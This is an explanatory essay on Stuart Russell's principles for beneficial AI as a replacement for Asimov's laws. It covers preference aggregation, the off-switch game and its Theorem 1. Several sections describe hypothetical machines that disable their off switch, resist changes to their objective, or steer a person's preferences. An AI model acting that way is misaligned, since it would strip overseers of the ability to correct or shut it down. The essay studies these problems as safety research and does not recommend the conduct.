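# Stuart Russell's three principles for beneficial machines as a replacement for Asimov's laws

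## Asimov's laws and the three principles proposed to replace them

Stuart Russell proposed three principles for designing artificial intelligence (AI) so that people keep control of it as it grows more capable. Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig. He set out the principles for general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019). Roughly, a machine's only aim should be to satisfy people's preferences, it should start out unsure what those preferences are, and it should learn about them from what people do.

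Russell has compared the first principle with one of the Three Laws of Robotics, which the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov devised in the 1940s. Asimov's laws are commands to a robot, whereas Russell's principles describe a robot's purpose and how much it knows at the start. Most of the differences between the two schemes follow from this.

### The laws and the robot that walked in circles

Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, a short story set on Mercury, stated the three laws explicitly for the first time. In order of priority:

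1. A robot may not injure a human being, nor may it stand by while one comes to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two.

The plot of "Runaround" centers on a conflict that the ranking of the laws fails to settle, although on paper it settles every one. Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, need selenium to repair the photo-cell banks that protect their station from the sun, and without it they will slowly roast. Donovan sends a robot nicknamed Speedy to a selenium pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy has not returned and is circling the pool, reciting Gilbert and Sullivan.

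Powell works out that each law acts in a robot's brain as a "potential", a push of a certain strength, and that the stronger push wins. An order normally outweighs danger to the robot. But Speedy's model is as expensive as a battleship, so the manufacturer strengthened its Third Law, and Donovan gave his order casually, which left the Second Law's push weak. Volcanic gas near the pool contains carbon monoxide, which eats away at iron, so the danger grows as Speedy gets closer. The two pushes cancel out at a certain distance, and Speedy circles the pool there.

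The men first try to force Speedy off the circle by throwing jars of oxalic acid, which gives off more carbon monoxide in the heat. This moves the point of balance, so he retreats, but he returns as the gas drifts away. Then Powell walks out into sunlight that his suit can withstand for about twenty minutes and calls for help. The old robot he rode out on comes after him even though he orders it to stop, because the First Law overrides the Second. Speedy snaps out of his confusion and carries Powell to the shade.

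The failure here comes less from the ranking of the laws than from the strength given to each, which someone had to choose. The manufacturer chose it in advance, based on the robot's cost, without knowing that two men would be stranded on Mercury. Donovan's order also left out the most important fact, that he and Powell would die without the selenium. Had Speedy known this, the First Law would presumably have applied from the start.

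### The standard model and King Midas

Russell mainly criticizes what he calls the standard model, in which engineers build a machine that is good at optimizing, give it a fixed objective, and let it pursue that objective. He thinks this habit has shaped AI since the field began. *Human Compatible* traces it to a definition of intelligence under which people are intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives. AI researchers applied the same definition to machines, but machines have no objectives of their own, so people supply them.

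This arrangement takes many forms. A route planner gets a goal and a cost function and looks for the path that minimizes that function. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, gets a numerical reward and finds the behavior that maximizes the total reward over time. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell adds that control theorists, statisticians and economists work the same way, each minimizing or maximizing their own quantity.

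Russell worries about the step where a person writes the objective down. In Russell and Woodson (2020), an interview for the Carnegie Council, he illustrates the problem with King Midas, who asked the gods that everything he touched should turn to gold. The gods granted his request, and Midas died in misery and starvation. Russell also cites stories in which a genie grants three wishes and the third is used to undo the first two. Midas cared about eating but left food out of his request, as people leave out nearly everything they take for granted, and an optimizer gives no weight to what its objective omits.

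This problem gets worse as machines become more capable. Russell says in the same interview that chess programs have been safe partly because they are too stupid to think of bribing the referee or hypnotizing the opponent. His best-known example appears in his 2016 *Scientific American* article, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* A robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its own off switch, because it cannot fetch coffee once somebody has switched it off. The robot has this reason to survive even though nobody programmed a survival instinct into it, and almost any other objective would give it the same reason.

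Russell believes that social media is already a case of the Midas problem. The systems that choose what users see are typically set to maximize clicks. Users with predictable tastes click more, so according to Russell the systems learn to make users more predictable. *Human Compatible* lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. The later essay says more cautiously that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization and extremism. The argument supports about that much, since it concerns only what maximizing clicks rewards a system for learning. Showing how much this explains any country's politics would take separate evidence.

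Russell also argues that the original mistake was applying the old definition of intelligence to machines. The definition suits people because they are entitled to pursue their own objectives. Machines are not, so their actions should achieve *our* objectives. If someone could write those down completely and correctly, the standard model would apply as a special case. Russell thinks this is unlikely, and the three principles are for the case where nobody can specify our objectives that well.

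### The wording of the principles, and how it changed

The 2019 version reads as follows, with a gloss on each:

1. "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." A person's preferences are a ranking of possible futures, and everything the person cares about counts towards the ranking.
2. "The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." It begins with many candidate rankings and a probability for each.
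3. "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior." Behavior covers choices of every kind, including what people say and write.

The Scientific American article three years earlier stated the principles in terms of "values". The machine's purpose was to maximize the realization of human values, and Russell added that it had no purpose of its own and "no innate desire to protect itself". It was initially uncertain what those values were and might never become completely certain. The third principle required only that the machine be able to learn about values by watching people choose. The 2019 wording goes further by making behavior the ultimate source of all information about preferences.

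*Human Compatible* uses the word "preferences" instead of "values" because audiences had misunderstood "values". In economics and AI, the word means roughly the desirability of an outcome, even one as trivial as getting a pizza, but in everyday speech it means moral convictions. Russell had already warned against the moral reading in a 2017 TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, where he explained that he meant whatever a person would prefer their life to be like. People still thought he planned to install one man's moral code in every machine, and asked whose values he was going to put in. Russell answers that nobody should put any in. The machine should learn to predict, for each person separately, which life that person would prefer, so billions of people would require billions of models.

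The later statement of the principles also omits two phrases from 2016. One, about self-protection, was redundant because a machine with only one objective has no separate goal of protecting itself. The other, that the machine might never become certain, is a bigger loss. "Initially uncertain" leaves open how long the uncertainty lasts, and the best-known objection to the proposal starts from that ambiguity.

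Russell addresses the principles to people who design machines. The forum post *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead* likewise describes them as a guide for researchers and developers rather than rigid laws to hardcode. Asimov's robots carry their laws inside them, but a machine designed according to Russell's principles would not consult them before acting. This difference is easy to miss because both sets are numbered lists of three.

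In a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell explains that some common kinds of reinforcement learning system contain no representation of their objective. A reward signal shapes the system's behavior during training, but the finished system contains nothing that it could inspect and find mistaken. Russell calls the objective "the constitution of the machine". Adding the sentence "be uncertain about human preferences" to such a system would not make it uncertain. A designer has to build in the uncertainty as a set of probabilities and a method for revising them.

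Russell's three principles leave a great deal of work to the designer, because they do not specify the probabilities, the method, or how behavior reveals preference. Russell acknowledges this, writing that the phrase "provably beneficial" in one of his chapter titles is an aspiration rather than a promise.

### Preferences and beliefs as numbers

The arguments about the principles use a few terms from decision theory, which one example can introduce. A host is ordering pizza for a guest and doesn't know whether the guest likes mushrooms.

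*Utility* is a number for how strongly someone prefers an outcome. Say that a mushroom pizza has a utility of 10 for a guest who likes mushrooms and −20 for one who can't stand them, while a plain pizza has a utility of 4 either way. The host thinks it 60 percent likely that this guest likes mushrooms. That starting probability, before any further evidence, is the *prior*. The *expected utility* of a choice is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by probability:

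- mushroom pizza: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- plain pizza: 4

So the host should order the plain one. Russell's essay traces this idea to Antoine Arnauld, who proposed in 1662 that people should maximize expected value, and Daniel Bernoulli, who replaced money with utility in 1738. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its axioms in 1944.

Now suppose that at lunch, before the order goes in, the guest picks the mushroom risotto, which someone who likes mushrooms would do half the time and someone who hates them one time in twenty. The host multiplies each prior probability by the matching probability of that choice: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for liking mushrooms and 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 for hating them. Rescaling these to add up to one gives about 94 percent and 6 percent. These probabilities, updated on the evidence, are the *posterior*. The mushroom pizza now has an expected utility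 of about 8.1, higher than that of the plain one.

The host's uncertainty matters only because she can learn something. If she could not, she could replace the two possible guests with a single average guest, for whom mushroom is worth −2 and plain is worth 4, and behave exactly as if she were certain. Russell concedes in the essay that a designer can average away uncertainty about the objective when nothing will ever resolve it. This shortcut fails when more evidence may arrive. Before lunch, there is a 32 percent chance that the guest will choose the risotto, in which case the host gets 8.1, and a 68 percent chance that the guest will choose some other dish, in which case the host orders plain and gets 4. Waiting until after lunch is therefore worth about 5.3 on average, compared with 4 for ordering right away.

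A machine with a fixed objective gains nothing from that kind of waiting. Russell thinks the main difference between the standard model and his own is that, in his, information about preferences keeps flowing from people to the machine while it runs. He points out that AI researchers stopped assuming in the 1980s that a machine knows the exact state of the world, and he finds it hard to say why most of them kept assuming that it knows the objective.

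### The laws beside the principles

Russell's first principle absorbs Asimov's First Law. People strongly prefer not to be hurt, so a machine that serves their preferences has a reason not to hurt them and needs no separate definition of harm. The change also removes the law's absolute priority. A robot that may never allow someone to come to harm would have to keep people off ski slopes, while one that serves preferences would let them ski if they prefer to despite the risk. But no harm is then absolutely forbidden. The machine gives harm great weight but still balances it against other things people want, so the protection is only as good as its estimate of their preferences.

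The role of orders changes more. An Asimov robot must obey an order unless doing so would lead to harm. Under the third principle, an order is human behavior and therefore evidence of what the person wants. "Fetch me a coffee" is good evidence that the speaker would like a coffee, but no evidence that coffee matters more than everything else. *Human Compatible* extends this to all communication, which machines should treat "as moves in a game rather than as statements of fact". In Speedy's case, Donovan's offhand tone fixed the strength of the robot's drive to obey. A machine on Russell's plan could take the tone as a weak hint that the errand was routine and weigh that against the failing photo-cell banks.

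A machine following Russell's principles would sometimes refuse a request. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Russell imagines one that refuses to tie a person's shoelaces because people, in the long run, do not want to become helpless. Asimov's Second Law would require the robot to tie them. Russell's case against plain obedience depends on whether people should welcome a machine with that much discretion.

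Russell criticizes the third law by name. In the 2017 talk he said that his first principle violates it, because his robot has no interest in preserving its own existence. In the podcast he called the law "strictly unnecessary". People want a machine to stay in working order because they benefit from it, and the first principle already covers that. The two remarks are consistent because Russell's robot places no intrinsic value on its own existence but protects itself as long as that is useful to somebody. In "Runaround", self-protection is a drive in its own right, and although it ranks last, it is strong enough to keep the robot from carrying out an order on which two lives depend.

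Still, removing the third law does not remove the motive for self-preservation. The coffee robot had no such law but still had a reason to disable its off switch. A machine that was sure it knew what people preferred, and sure it was delivering it, would have a similar reason. The second principle, which has no counterpart in Asimov's laws, has to address this problem by making the machine uncertain about human preferences. Russell claims that a machine unsure of what people want has something to gain from letting them switch it off, a result he and his colleagues derived in a model called the off-switch game.

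## The first principle: serving only human preferences

Russell uses "preferences" to mean a person's ranking of possible futures. *Human Compatible* explains the ranking by imagining that someone watches two films, each showing in full detail a life they might lead from now on. They then say which life they would rather have, or that they don't mind. Their answers for every such pair of lives make up the ranking. It includes what happens to other people, and events after the person's death, as far as the person cares about those.

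### What counts as a preference

A man who wants to give up smoking might ask his household robot for a cigarette. Neither this instruction nor the craving behind it, which will pass in ten minutes, is his preference in Russell's sense, because he would rather lead the life in which he quits. If he knew the medical facts and still ranked the life with cigarettes first, his preference would be to smoke, even though smoking is bad for his welfare. His ranking shows how much he cares about any children in the room, which may be less than he should, so it does not settle the moral question of whether he ought to smoke near them.

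Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, similarly distinguishes instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as things a machine could align with in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He discusses the work of Russell's group under "revealed preferences", where the machine does what a person's behavior shows they prefer. The label fits Russell only loosely. A machine that served revealed preferences would keep the reluctant smoker supplied with cigarettes, since he buys a pack every day. For Russell, the purchases are evidence of the man's preference ranking but could equally be evidence of addiction, and the two are hard to tell apart from behavior alone.

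In *Free Will and Machines*, Li (2021) examines the first principle using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, and second-order desires, such as wanting not to want one. A ranking of whole lives can reflect both, because the lives differ in what a person craves as well as in whether he smokes. But the ranking doesn't automatically favor the second-order desire. If he ranks the smoker's life higher despite his regrets, the machine has to follow that ranking.

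### What "only" rules out

The word "only" excludes anything the machine might value for its own sake, including the self-preservation in Asimov's third law. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell compares this with hiring someone. Employees have interests of their own, so an employer has to give them a reason to act in the employer's interest. The robot needs no such incentive because it has no interests of its own.

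Serving only human preferences is easy to accept as long as machines have no experiences. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Russell said that if they did, people might be unable to continue the enterprise at all, because keeping control could mean inflicting unlimited suffering on sentient beings. His interviewer suggested building machines that are happy whenever they satisfy people. Russell disliked that too, and compared it to drugging human beings so that they are content to be servants forever. The first principle gives no weight to a machine's suffering unless people care about it, so Russell's answer draws on a moral judgment from outside the principle.

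The principle is also restricted to human preferences, so animals, forests and people not yet born count only as far as living people care about them. Gabriel thinks this is a weak basis for taking the distant future into account, since concern for descendants probably fades the further away they are. Anyone who believes that a whale's pain matters regardless of what people think must either reject Russell's wording of the principle or hope that enough people come to agree.

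### Adding up many people's preferences

When people's preferences conflict, the principle needs a rule for resolving the conflict. In his 2017 talk, Russell imagines a man who has double-booked an anniversary dinner and a meeting with the secretary-general. His machine solves the problem by having the secretary-general's plane delayed, acting only for its owner and inconveniencing everyone on board.

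Russell answers that the machine must respect everybody's preferences. Taken literally, this creates the opposite problem. In the same talk, he describes a robot that refuses to cook for its hungry owner and leaves for South Sudan, where people need help more urgently.

The usual argument for a particular rule comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out its assumptions:

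- Each person's preferences obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so a utility function can represent them.
- The machine's preferences obey the same axioms.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the machine does too. The options may be gambles.
- Everyone has the same beliefs about how likely things are.

The machine must therefore maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities, U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ, with weights that don't depend on the outcome.

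A machine that tries to be fair by looking only at whoever ends up worse off can pick an option that everyone it serves likes less. Suppose Ann and Bob share such a machine. Plan A gives Ann a utility of 10 and Bob 0, plan B does the reverse, and plan C gives each of them 4. Tossing a coin between A and B is worth 5 to each of them on average, so both prefer the toss to C. But one of them ends up with nothing however the coin lands, so the machine scores the toss at 0 and C at 4, and picks C. A machine that adds utilities scores the toss at 10 and C at 8, and picks the toss. Still, the fair machine may not be wrong, since some people would think it right to avoid an outcome where one person has nothing, even if both were willing to gamble.

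The assumption about beliefs is also strong. Two people who disagree about the odds may both welcome a bet because each expects to win. Unanimity then requires the machine to approve the bet, even though one of them is sure to regret it.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. He argued separately that they should be equal, because someone choosing for society without knowing which person they would be should give each possibility the same probability. But equal weights are meaningful only if everyone's utilities are on a common scale, and a utility function records only how one person's options compare with each other. If all of Bob's utilities are multiplied by 100, they still describe the same choices, but his preferences now count 100 times as much against Ann's in the sum. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gets so much more utility from everything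 than other people do that maximizing the sum would mean giving it everything.

A designer can impose a common scale on people's utilities. One model in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) assumes that each person's utilities over the available options add up to one, so nobody can dominate by having bigger numbers. The drawback is that a person who will die without one of the options counts for no more than a person who would merely enjoy one of them.

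Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that some comparisons are easy: one person's severe illness outweighs another's inconvenience in wearing a mask. They argue that even these need a moral justification, and that utility theory can't provide one. Russell lists this problem among his essay's open questions. It is a large gap, because the principle gives no guidance when two people disagree until someone solves the problem.

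They also doubt that anyone would build an impartial machine. Every developer that realistically could depends on investors and customers and answers to a government, and none of these wants its interests weighed equally with everybody else's. Few households, for example, would pay for the robot that leaves for South Sudan.

### Why people would misreport their preferences

Adding up preferences gives people a reason to misrepresent them. Suppose two housemates take turns setting the thermostat while a robot watches, and the robot then keeps the house at the average of their settings. Ann likes 20 degrees and Bob likes 24. If both are honest, they get 22. Bob does better by setting it to 28, because the average is then the 24 he wants. This problem wouldn't arise with one person and one machine, since the machine is trying to give that person what they want.

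Russell and several colleagues studied this in two papers on assistance games in which one machine works for several people, each of whom knows only their own payoff. The later paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), applies a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to robots that learn from demonstrations. A method is "straightforward" if each person has a best way to behave that doesn't depend on what the others do. Gibbard's result implies that every straightforward method either allows only two possible outcomes, lets a single person choose the outcome, or is a random mixture of such methods.

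Working out how to mislead the robot is also computationally easy. A common learning method infers a reward function whose best behavior has the same average features as the demonstrations, which extends the thermostat example to several features. Fickinger and colleagues give a procedure that finds a selfish person's best demonstration in polynomial time, so the calculation stays manageable as the problem grows. In the earlier paper, they tested strategic demonstration on a small grid with two simulated people. When their tastes overlapped, the second person did best by demonstrating honestly. When the first cared only about a feature that was worthless to the second, the second gained by demonstrating something other than what they liked best.

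The proposed remedy is to learn from behavior that has consequences of its own. Bob, for example, has to live at 28 degrees to pretend that he likes it. The parameter β measures how much a person cares about the direct results of a demonstration, relative to what the robot does afterwards. If rewards are whole numbers no greater than M, every method becomes straightforward once β exceeds M, because no gain from misleading the robot can make up for the direct loss. A smaller β also helps. In a vote by three people on three options, the share of possible preferences for which the best vote depends on the other voters falls from a third at β = 0 to a ninth at β = 1.

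Fickinger and colleagues connect this with Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to make racist remarks within 24 hours. The researchers think this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks can get them into trouble.

The remedy looks weaker for more capable machines. A demonstration may last an hour while the robot acts on it for years, which makes β small, and according to the earlier paper, demonstrations matter less to people the more often the robot acts. Honest demonstrations also reveal only part of what people prefer. If one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0 and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option has the highest total, but neither person would choose it while the robot watched. In the later paper's partial solution, the robot stops rewarding choices that people have already made, so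 that they go on to reveal their second and third choices.

### Malicious, adaptive and manipulated preferences

A machine perhaps ought not to serve some preferences, even if people report them honestly. Russell wrote in Scientific American that some people are plain evil, and that machines should neither help nor imitate them. In the talk, he explains why a machine wouldn't imitate them. It might understand that a passport official takes bribes to pay for his children's schooling, and would help with the schooling. This works because the official wants the bribe for something else, but it wouldn't work for a sadist, who wants the other person's pain itself.

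Counting everyone's preferences protects the victim up to a point, since the victim's aversion to pain is usually stronger than the sadist's enjoyment. But if a thousand spectators each gain 1 from watching a man suffer and he loses 500, the sum favors the show. *Human Compatible* represents the problem by splitting Ann's utility in two:

U(Ann) = w(Ann) + c × w(Bob)

Here w is how well each person's own life is going, and c is how much Ann cares about Bob. If c is negative, Ann is a sadist. Harsanyi, whose 1977 essay on morality Russell cites on this question, held that goodwill towards one person never obliges anyone to help that person hurt another. He would leave preferences for hurting others out of the sum, and Russell agrees in his book. This stops the show, but the machine then serves only the preferences that pass a moral test written by a designer, rather than human preferences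 as it finds them.

Envy is harder to remove. Suppose Ann also loses e for every unit by which Bob is better off than she is. Her utility becomes

U(Ann) = (1 + e) × w(Ann) + (c − e) × w(Bob)

so envy reduces the weight on Bob's well-being just as sadism does. Yet much of what people want from a grand house or a place at the top of the class is to have more than others. Deleting every trace of this would discard preferences that most people hold and few consider evil. Russell's essay lists such "positional goods" as an open problem and gives no rule for them.

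Gabriel raises a case that fits neither description: preferences about other people's private lives. A man may want his neighbors to end a relationship he disapproves of, yet not wish them any unhappiness. If a million people mildly disapprove, their combined preferences could outweigh the couple's own. Excluding sadism doesn't protect the couple. They need something like a right, which adding up preferences doesn't provide.

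Preferences formed under oppression are a different problem. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people who have lived with misfortune and little hope may accept deprivation more easily than those raised in comfort. A machine that gave everyone what they asked for would therefore do the least for people whose hardship had lowered their expectations.

Russell's definition helps with part of this. Preferences range over whole lives, including lives that the person has never had a chance to choose, so a girl who never asks for schooling might still prefer a life in which she goes to school. A machine that considered only her choices would miss that. But the definition doesn't help if hardship has changed her preferences themselves, so that she sincerely prefers the life without school. Giving her more facts might not change her mind. Gabriel, following David Hume, points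 out that a person can be fully informed and reason soundly and still have any goal, including a harmful one.

A machine could also change a person's preferences. Suppose a woman wants to learn the piano. A machine can help her do so, leading to a life she would rate 6, or it can gradually persuade her that watching television is enough, leading to a life she would rate 9 by her new standards but 1 by her current ones. If the machine aims to make her as satisfied as possible by whatever standards she ends up with, it should persuade her. If it aims to realize her current preferences, it should help her learn the piano.

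So the danger depends on when the person has the preferences, which the first principle doesn't specify. Tying the machine to present preferences removes this particular reward for manipulation, but the woman may later come to like the cello for reasons of her own, and the machine would have a reason to prevent that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that serving current preferences can itself lead to manipulation. They argue that averaging over a person's past, present and future selves is no easy solution, because someone would have to decide how much weight each self gets. They think designers need to distinguish legitimate changes of mind from illegitimate ones, and that nobody has a clear account of the difference.

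The best answer within Russell's framework is that people also have preferences about how they change. The woman may prefer lives in which her tastes develop through experience and argument to lives in which a machine steers them. If so, a machine that counts only her preferences already has a reason not to steer her. But few people have worked out what they think about this, and the answer doesn't protect someone who doesn't mind being steered. Russell lists as unsolved both how to decide for a person whose preferences change and how to ensure that machines gain nothing by changing them.

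### The case for a different target

Gabriel concludes from cases like these that a machine can't become ethical just by learning from people's choices, because what people choose doesn't settle what they ought to choose. He thinks AI should follow moral principles, which could leave room for a person's wishes while also protecting rights and giving weight to animals and future people. He wants a fair process for selecting principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) makes the same argument, names Russell among those who favor preferences, and objects that preferences can be misinformed, irrational or unethical. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough.

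Russell could agree with that consensus, since he never treated behavior as the target. His definition covers cases where people harm themselves through ignorance or addiction, provided they would rank the healthier life higher. He also opposes having anyone put values into machines, which counts against Gabriel's alternative. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he explains that the values are very difficult to get right and that getting them wrong could be catastrophic. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel defines values too vaguely to be workable, and suggests looking instead at the criteria people use in choosing that aren't merely means to something else.

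The reply is a strong objection to a fixed list of values, but Gabriel is asking for a legitimate way to choose principles, not for a programmer to write such a list. Russell needs a way to choose principles too, because excluding sadistic preferences from the sum is a moral principle, and so is any way of weighting preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and question whether preferences are basic. They argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons such as honesty, beauty or loyalty to a friend. Knowing that someone prefers one option to another doesn't explain why. Someone who turns down a job at a tobacco company might dislike the commute or object to selling cigarettes, and a machine that doesn't know which will guess badly about the next offer. Sometimes a person's values also leave two options incomparable, so the person has no ranking of them for a machine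 to learn.

They would still let machines optimize preferences in narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people know how to trade cost against quality. But they propose that a general assistant should instead aim to meet the standards people agree on for a good assistant. Such an assistant helps with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer, lets the person's values develop without manipulating them, and may refuse to harm others. Other kinds of machine would have different standards. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the rules of the road.

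The objection about reasons is less damaging to Russell than it appears. The three principles allow a machine to model people's reasons, and it would have to do so to predict how people would rank unfamiliar lives. A ranking of whole lives can also include commitments that extend over time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that a utility function can represent something like keeping a promise if it covers entire sequences of events, though such a function is much harder to infer from behavior.

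Their proposal does better where people conflict. Drivers can agree to stop at red lights without agreeing whose journey matters more, so shared standards avoid much of the difficulty of comparing utilities. They also let an assistant refuse to help a sadist without calculating how much the sadist would enjoy it. The proposal is weaker in situations that nobody foresaw when agreeing on the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a machine could then follow the rules people *would* have agreed to. But the machine would have to predict what people would accept, which requires much of the same work as learning their preferences. A defender of Russell can fairly answer that the hardest part of the job still depends on something very like the first principle.

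The criticism has continued, though much of it now concerns how companies train language models. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) repeats the charge that developers have replaced values with preferences, and adds that current training methods treat preferences as fixed and the same for everyone. Russell doesn't assume that everyone has the same preferences, since he wants a separate model for each person. But the objection about change applies to his proposal until he can explain which of a person's changing preferences the machine should serve.

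Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize Russell's view but agree with him that a good assistant shouldn't presume to be certain what a person prefers or values. This is the first quality they ask of one.

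## The second principle: why an uncertain machine accepts being switched off

### Why a machine with a fixed goal would avoid shutdown

In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Russell answers in *Human Compatible* that this may not be possible, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Disabling the off switch therefore becomes a subgoal for a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee, as it does for a machine that has to cure cancer or calculate the digits of pi. Such a subgoal is called *instrumental* because it is only a means to another goal.

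Russell reduced the argument to a simple decision problem in an online dispute with Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If that chance is one in a thousand, the robot delivers the coffee with probability 0.999 if it leaves the person alone, and for certain if it presses the button. The objective gives the person no weight, so the robot's best plan is to press the button.

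LeCun replied that designers would have to be very foolish to build such a machine without safeguards in its objective, and that they could add new terms whenever it misbehaved. The neuroscientist Tony Zador, who had written an article with LeCun on the subject, doubted that attacking people would often be the best plan, since they might retaliate. Zador is right about many real situations, but the risk of retaliation changes the problem by giving the robot a reason not to press the button. A robot that expected no retaliation would still press it. LeCun's safeguards work only if designers foresee what the objective needs. Adding terms later also requires the machine to allow the change, and a machine with a fixed objective has the same reason to prevent this as to prevent shutdown.

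The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more careful objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He separates the claim that power or survival would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will seek either. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. He adds that seeking some power is very different from seeking enough to disempower humanity. This is a good reason to doubt that catastrophe follows from instrumental subgoals alone. It weakens the coffee argument less, because that argument concerns a machine with one objective and nothing to restrain it.

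Thorstad also doubts that advanced machines would take their objectives so literally. In his book, Russell imagines a system that gives everyone tumors because this is the fastest way to test cancer drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, whether it would do this if its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. The reply is evidence that a language model can recognize a bad reading of an instruction, but it is much weaker evidence about how a system trained to maximize some measured result would act.

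Russell's proposal doesn't depend on how likely the catastrophe is. If a fixed objective gives a machine even a slight reason to disable its off switch, designers would like to know what could give it a reason not to.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, 2016) models this as a single decision. A robot is considering an action that would give a person utility U. Shutdown counts as zero, so U is positive if the action would leave her better off than shutdown and negative if worse off. She knows U, but the robot has only a prior over it.

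The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person, for example by disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can tell her what it proposes to do and wait, and she then either switches it off or lets it go ahead. The payoffs are:

| Robot's move | Person chooses "off" | Person chooses "go ahead" |
|---|---|---|
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
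| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Her choice matters only in the top row. A game's table usually has a number for each player in every cell, but this one has a single number because the robot's payoff is the person's utility. The players have different information but no conflict of interest.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, an abstract model meant to represent many messier situations. They suggest that, at the extreme, the person could represent the human race and the robot all AI systems. The game leaves out deception, physical force and anything that unfolds over time.

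### Theorem 1

Theorem 1 assumes a person who judges correctly, so she lets the action go ahead if U is zero or more and otherwise switches the robot off. Deferring to her is then never worse for the robot than its other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might help her and might also harm her.

The proof needs two quantities, both calculated from the robot's prior. P stands for probability, E for expected value, and a vertical bar for "given that".

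- G = P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0]
- L = P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]

G is the benefit the robot expects from cases where the action turns out well, weighted by how likely they are. L is the corresponding harm from cases where it turns out badly. The three moves then have these expected utilities:

- act at once: G − L, since the person gets the good cases and the bad ones
- switch itself off: 0
- propose and wait: G, since she lets the good cases through and stops the bad ones

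The incentive to defer, which the paper writes as Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = G − max(G − L, 0) = min(L, G)

If the action looks good on average, the robot would otherwise have acted, so waiting gains it L, the harm the person prevents. If the action looks bad on average, the robot would otherwise have switched itself off, so waiting gains it G, the benefit it would have given up. Neither L nor G can be negative, which proves the first part of the theorem. Both are above zero when the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U, which proves the second part.

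In his slides on the Future of Life Institute website (2019), Russell says that the robot has a "positive incentive" to let people switch it off, while in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he calls the incentive "non-negative". The second wording is safer because the incentive can be zero. A robot that is certain the action is good has L = 0 and gains nothing by waiting, though it also loses nothing if the person judges correctly.

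### Booking the hotel

Russell illustrates the theorem with Robbie, the robot personal assistant of a woman called Harriet. Robbie can book her into an expensive hotel but doesn't know how she will feel about the place and its price. It treats every value between −40 and 60 as equally likely for what the booking is worth to her.

If Robbie books at once, the expected utility is 10, the midpoint of the range. Dropping the plan is worth 0. If those were the only options, Robbie would book the hotel, although there is a 40 percent chance that Harriet would rather it hadn't.

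Now suppose Robbie asks first. There is a 60 percent chance that the hotel is worth more than zero to Harriet, and in that case she approves. Her approval tells Robbie that the value lies between 0 and 60, so the average is now 30. If she refuses, the result is 0. Asking is therefore worth

0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

compared with 10 for booking outright. The difference of 8 is L in the theorem: a 40 percent chance of a bad hotel, multiplied by an average loss of 20.

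Russell also mentions the reverse case, in which the range runs from −60 to 40 and the average is −10. Acting alone, Robbie would drop the plan. Asking Harriet is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8, because she may approve a plan that looked bad on average, so her decision can lead Robbie to do more as well as less. The chance that she will approve also explains why an uncertain robot doesn't switch itself off to be safe, which would make it harmless but useless.

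The robot has an incentive to ask even when it is quite confident. In an example from *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), the robot puts the hotel's value between −10 and 90, so it is 90 percent sure that booking is a good idea. Booking has an expected value of 40 and asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the robot should still ask, though it gains only half a unit.

### Good's theorem on the value of information

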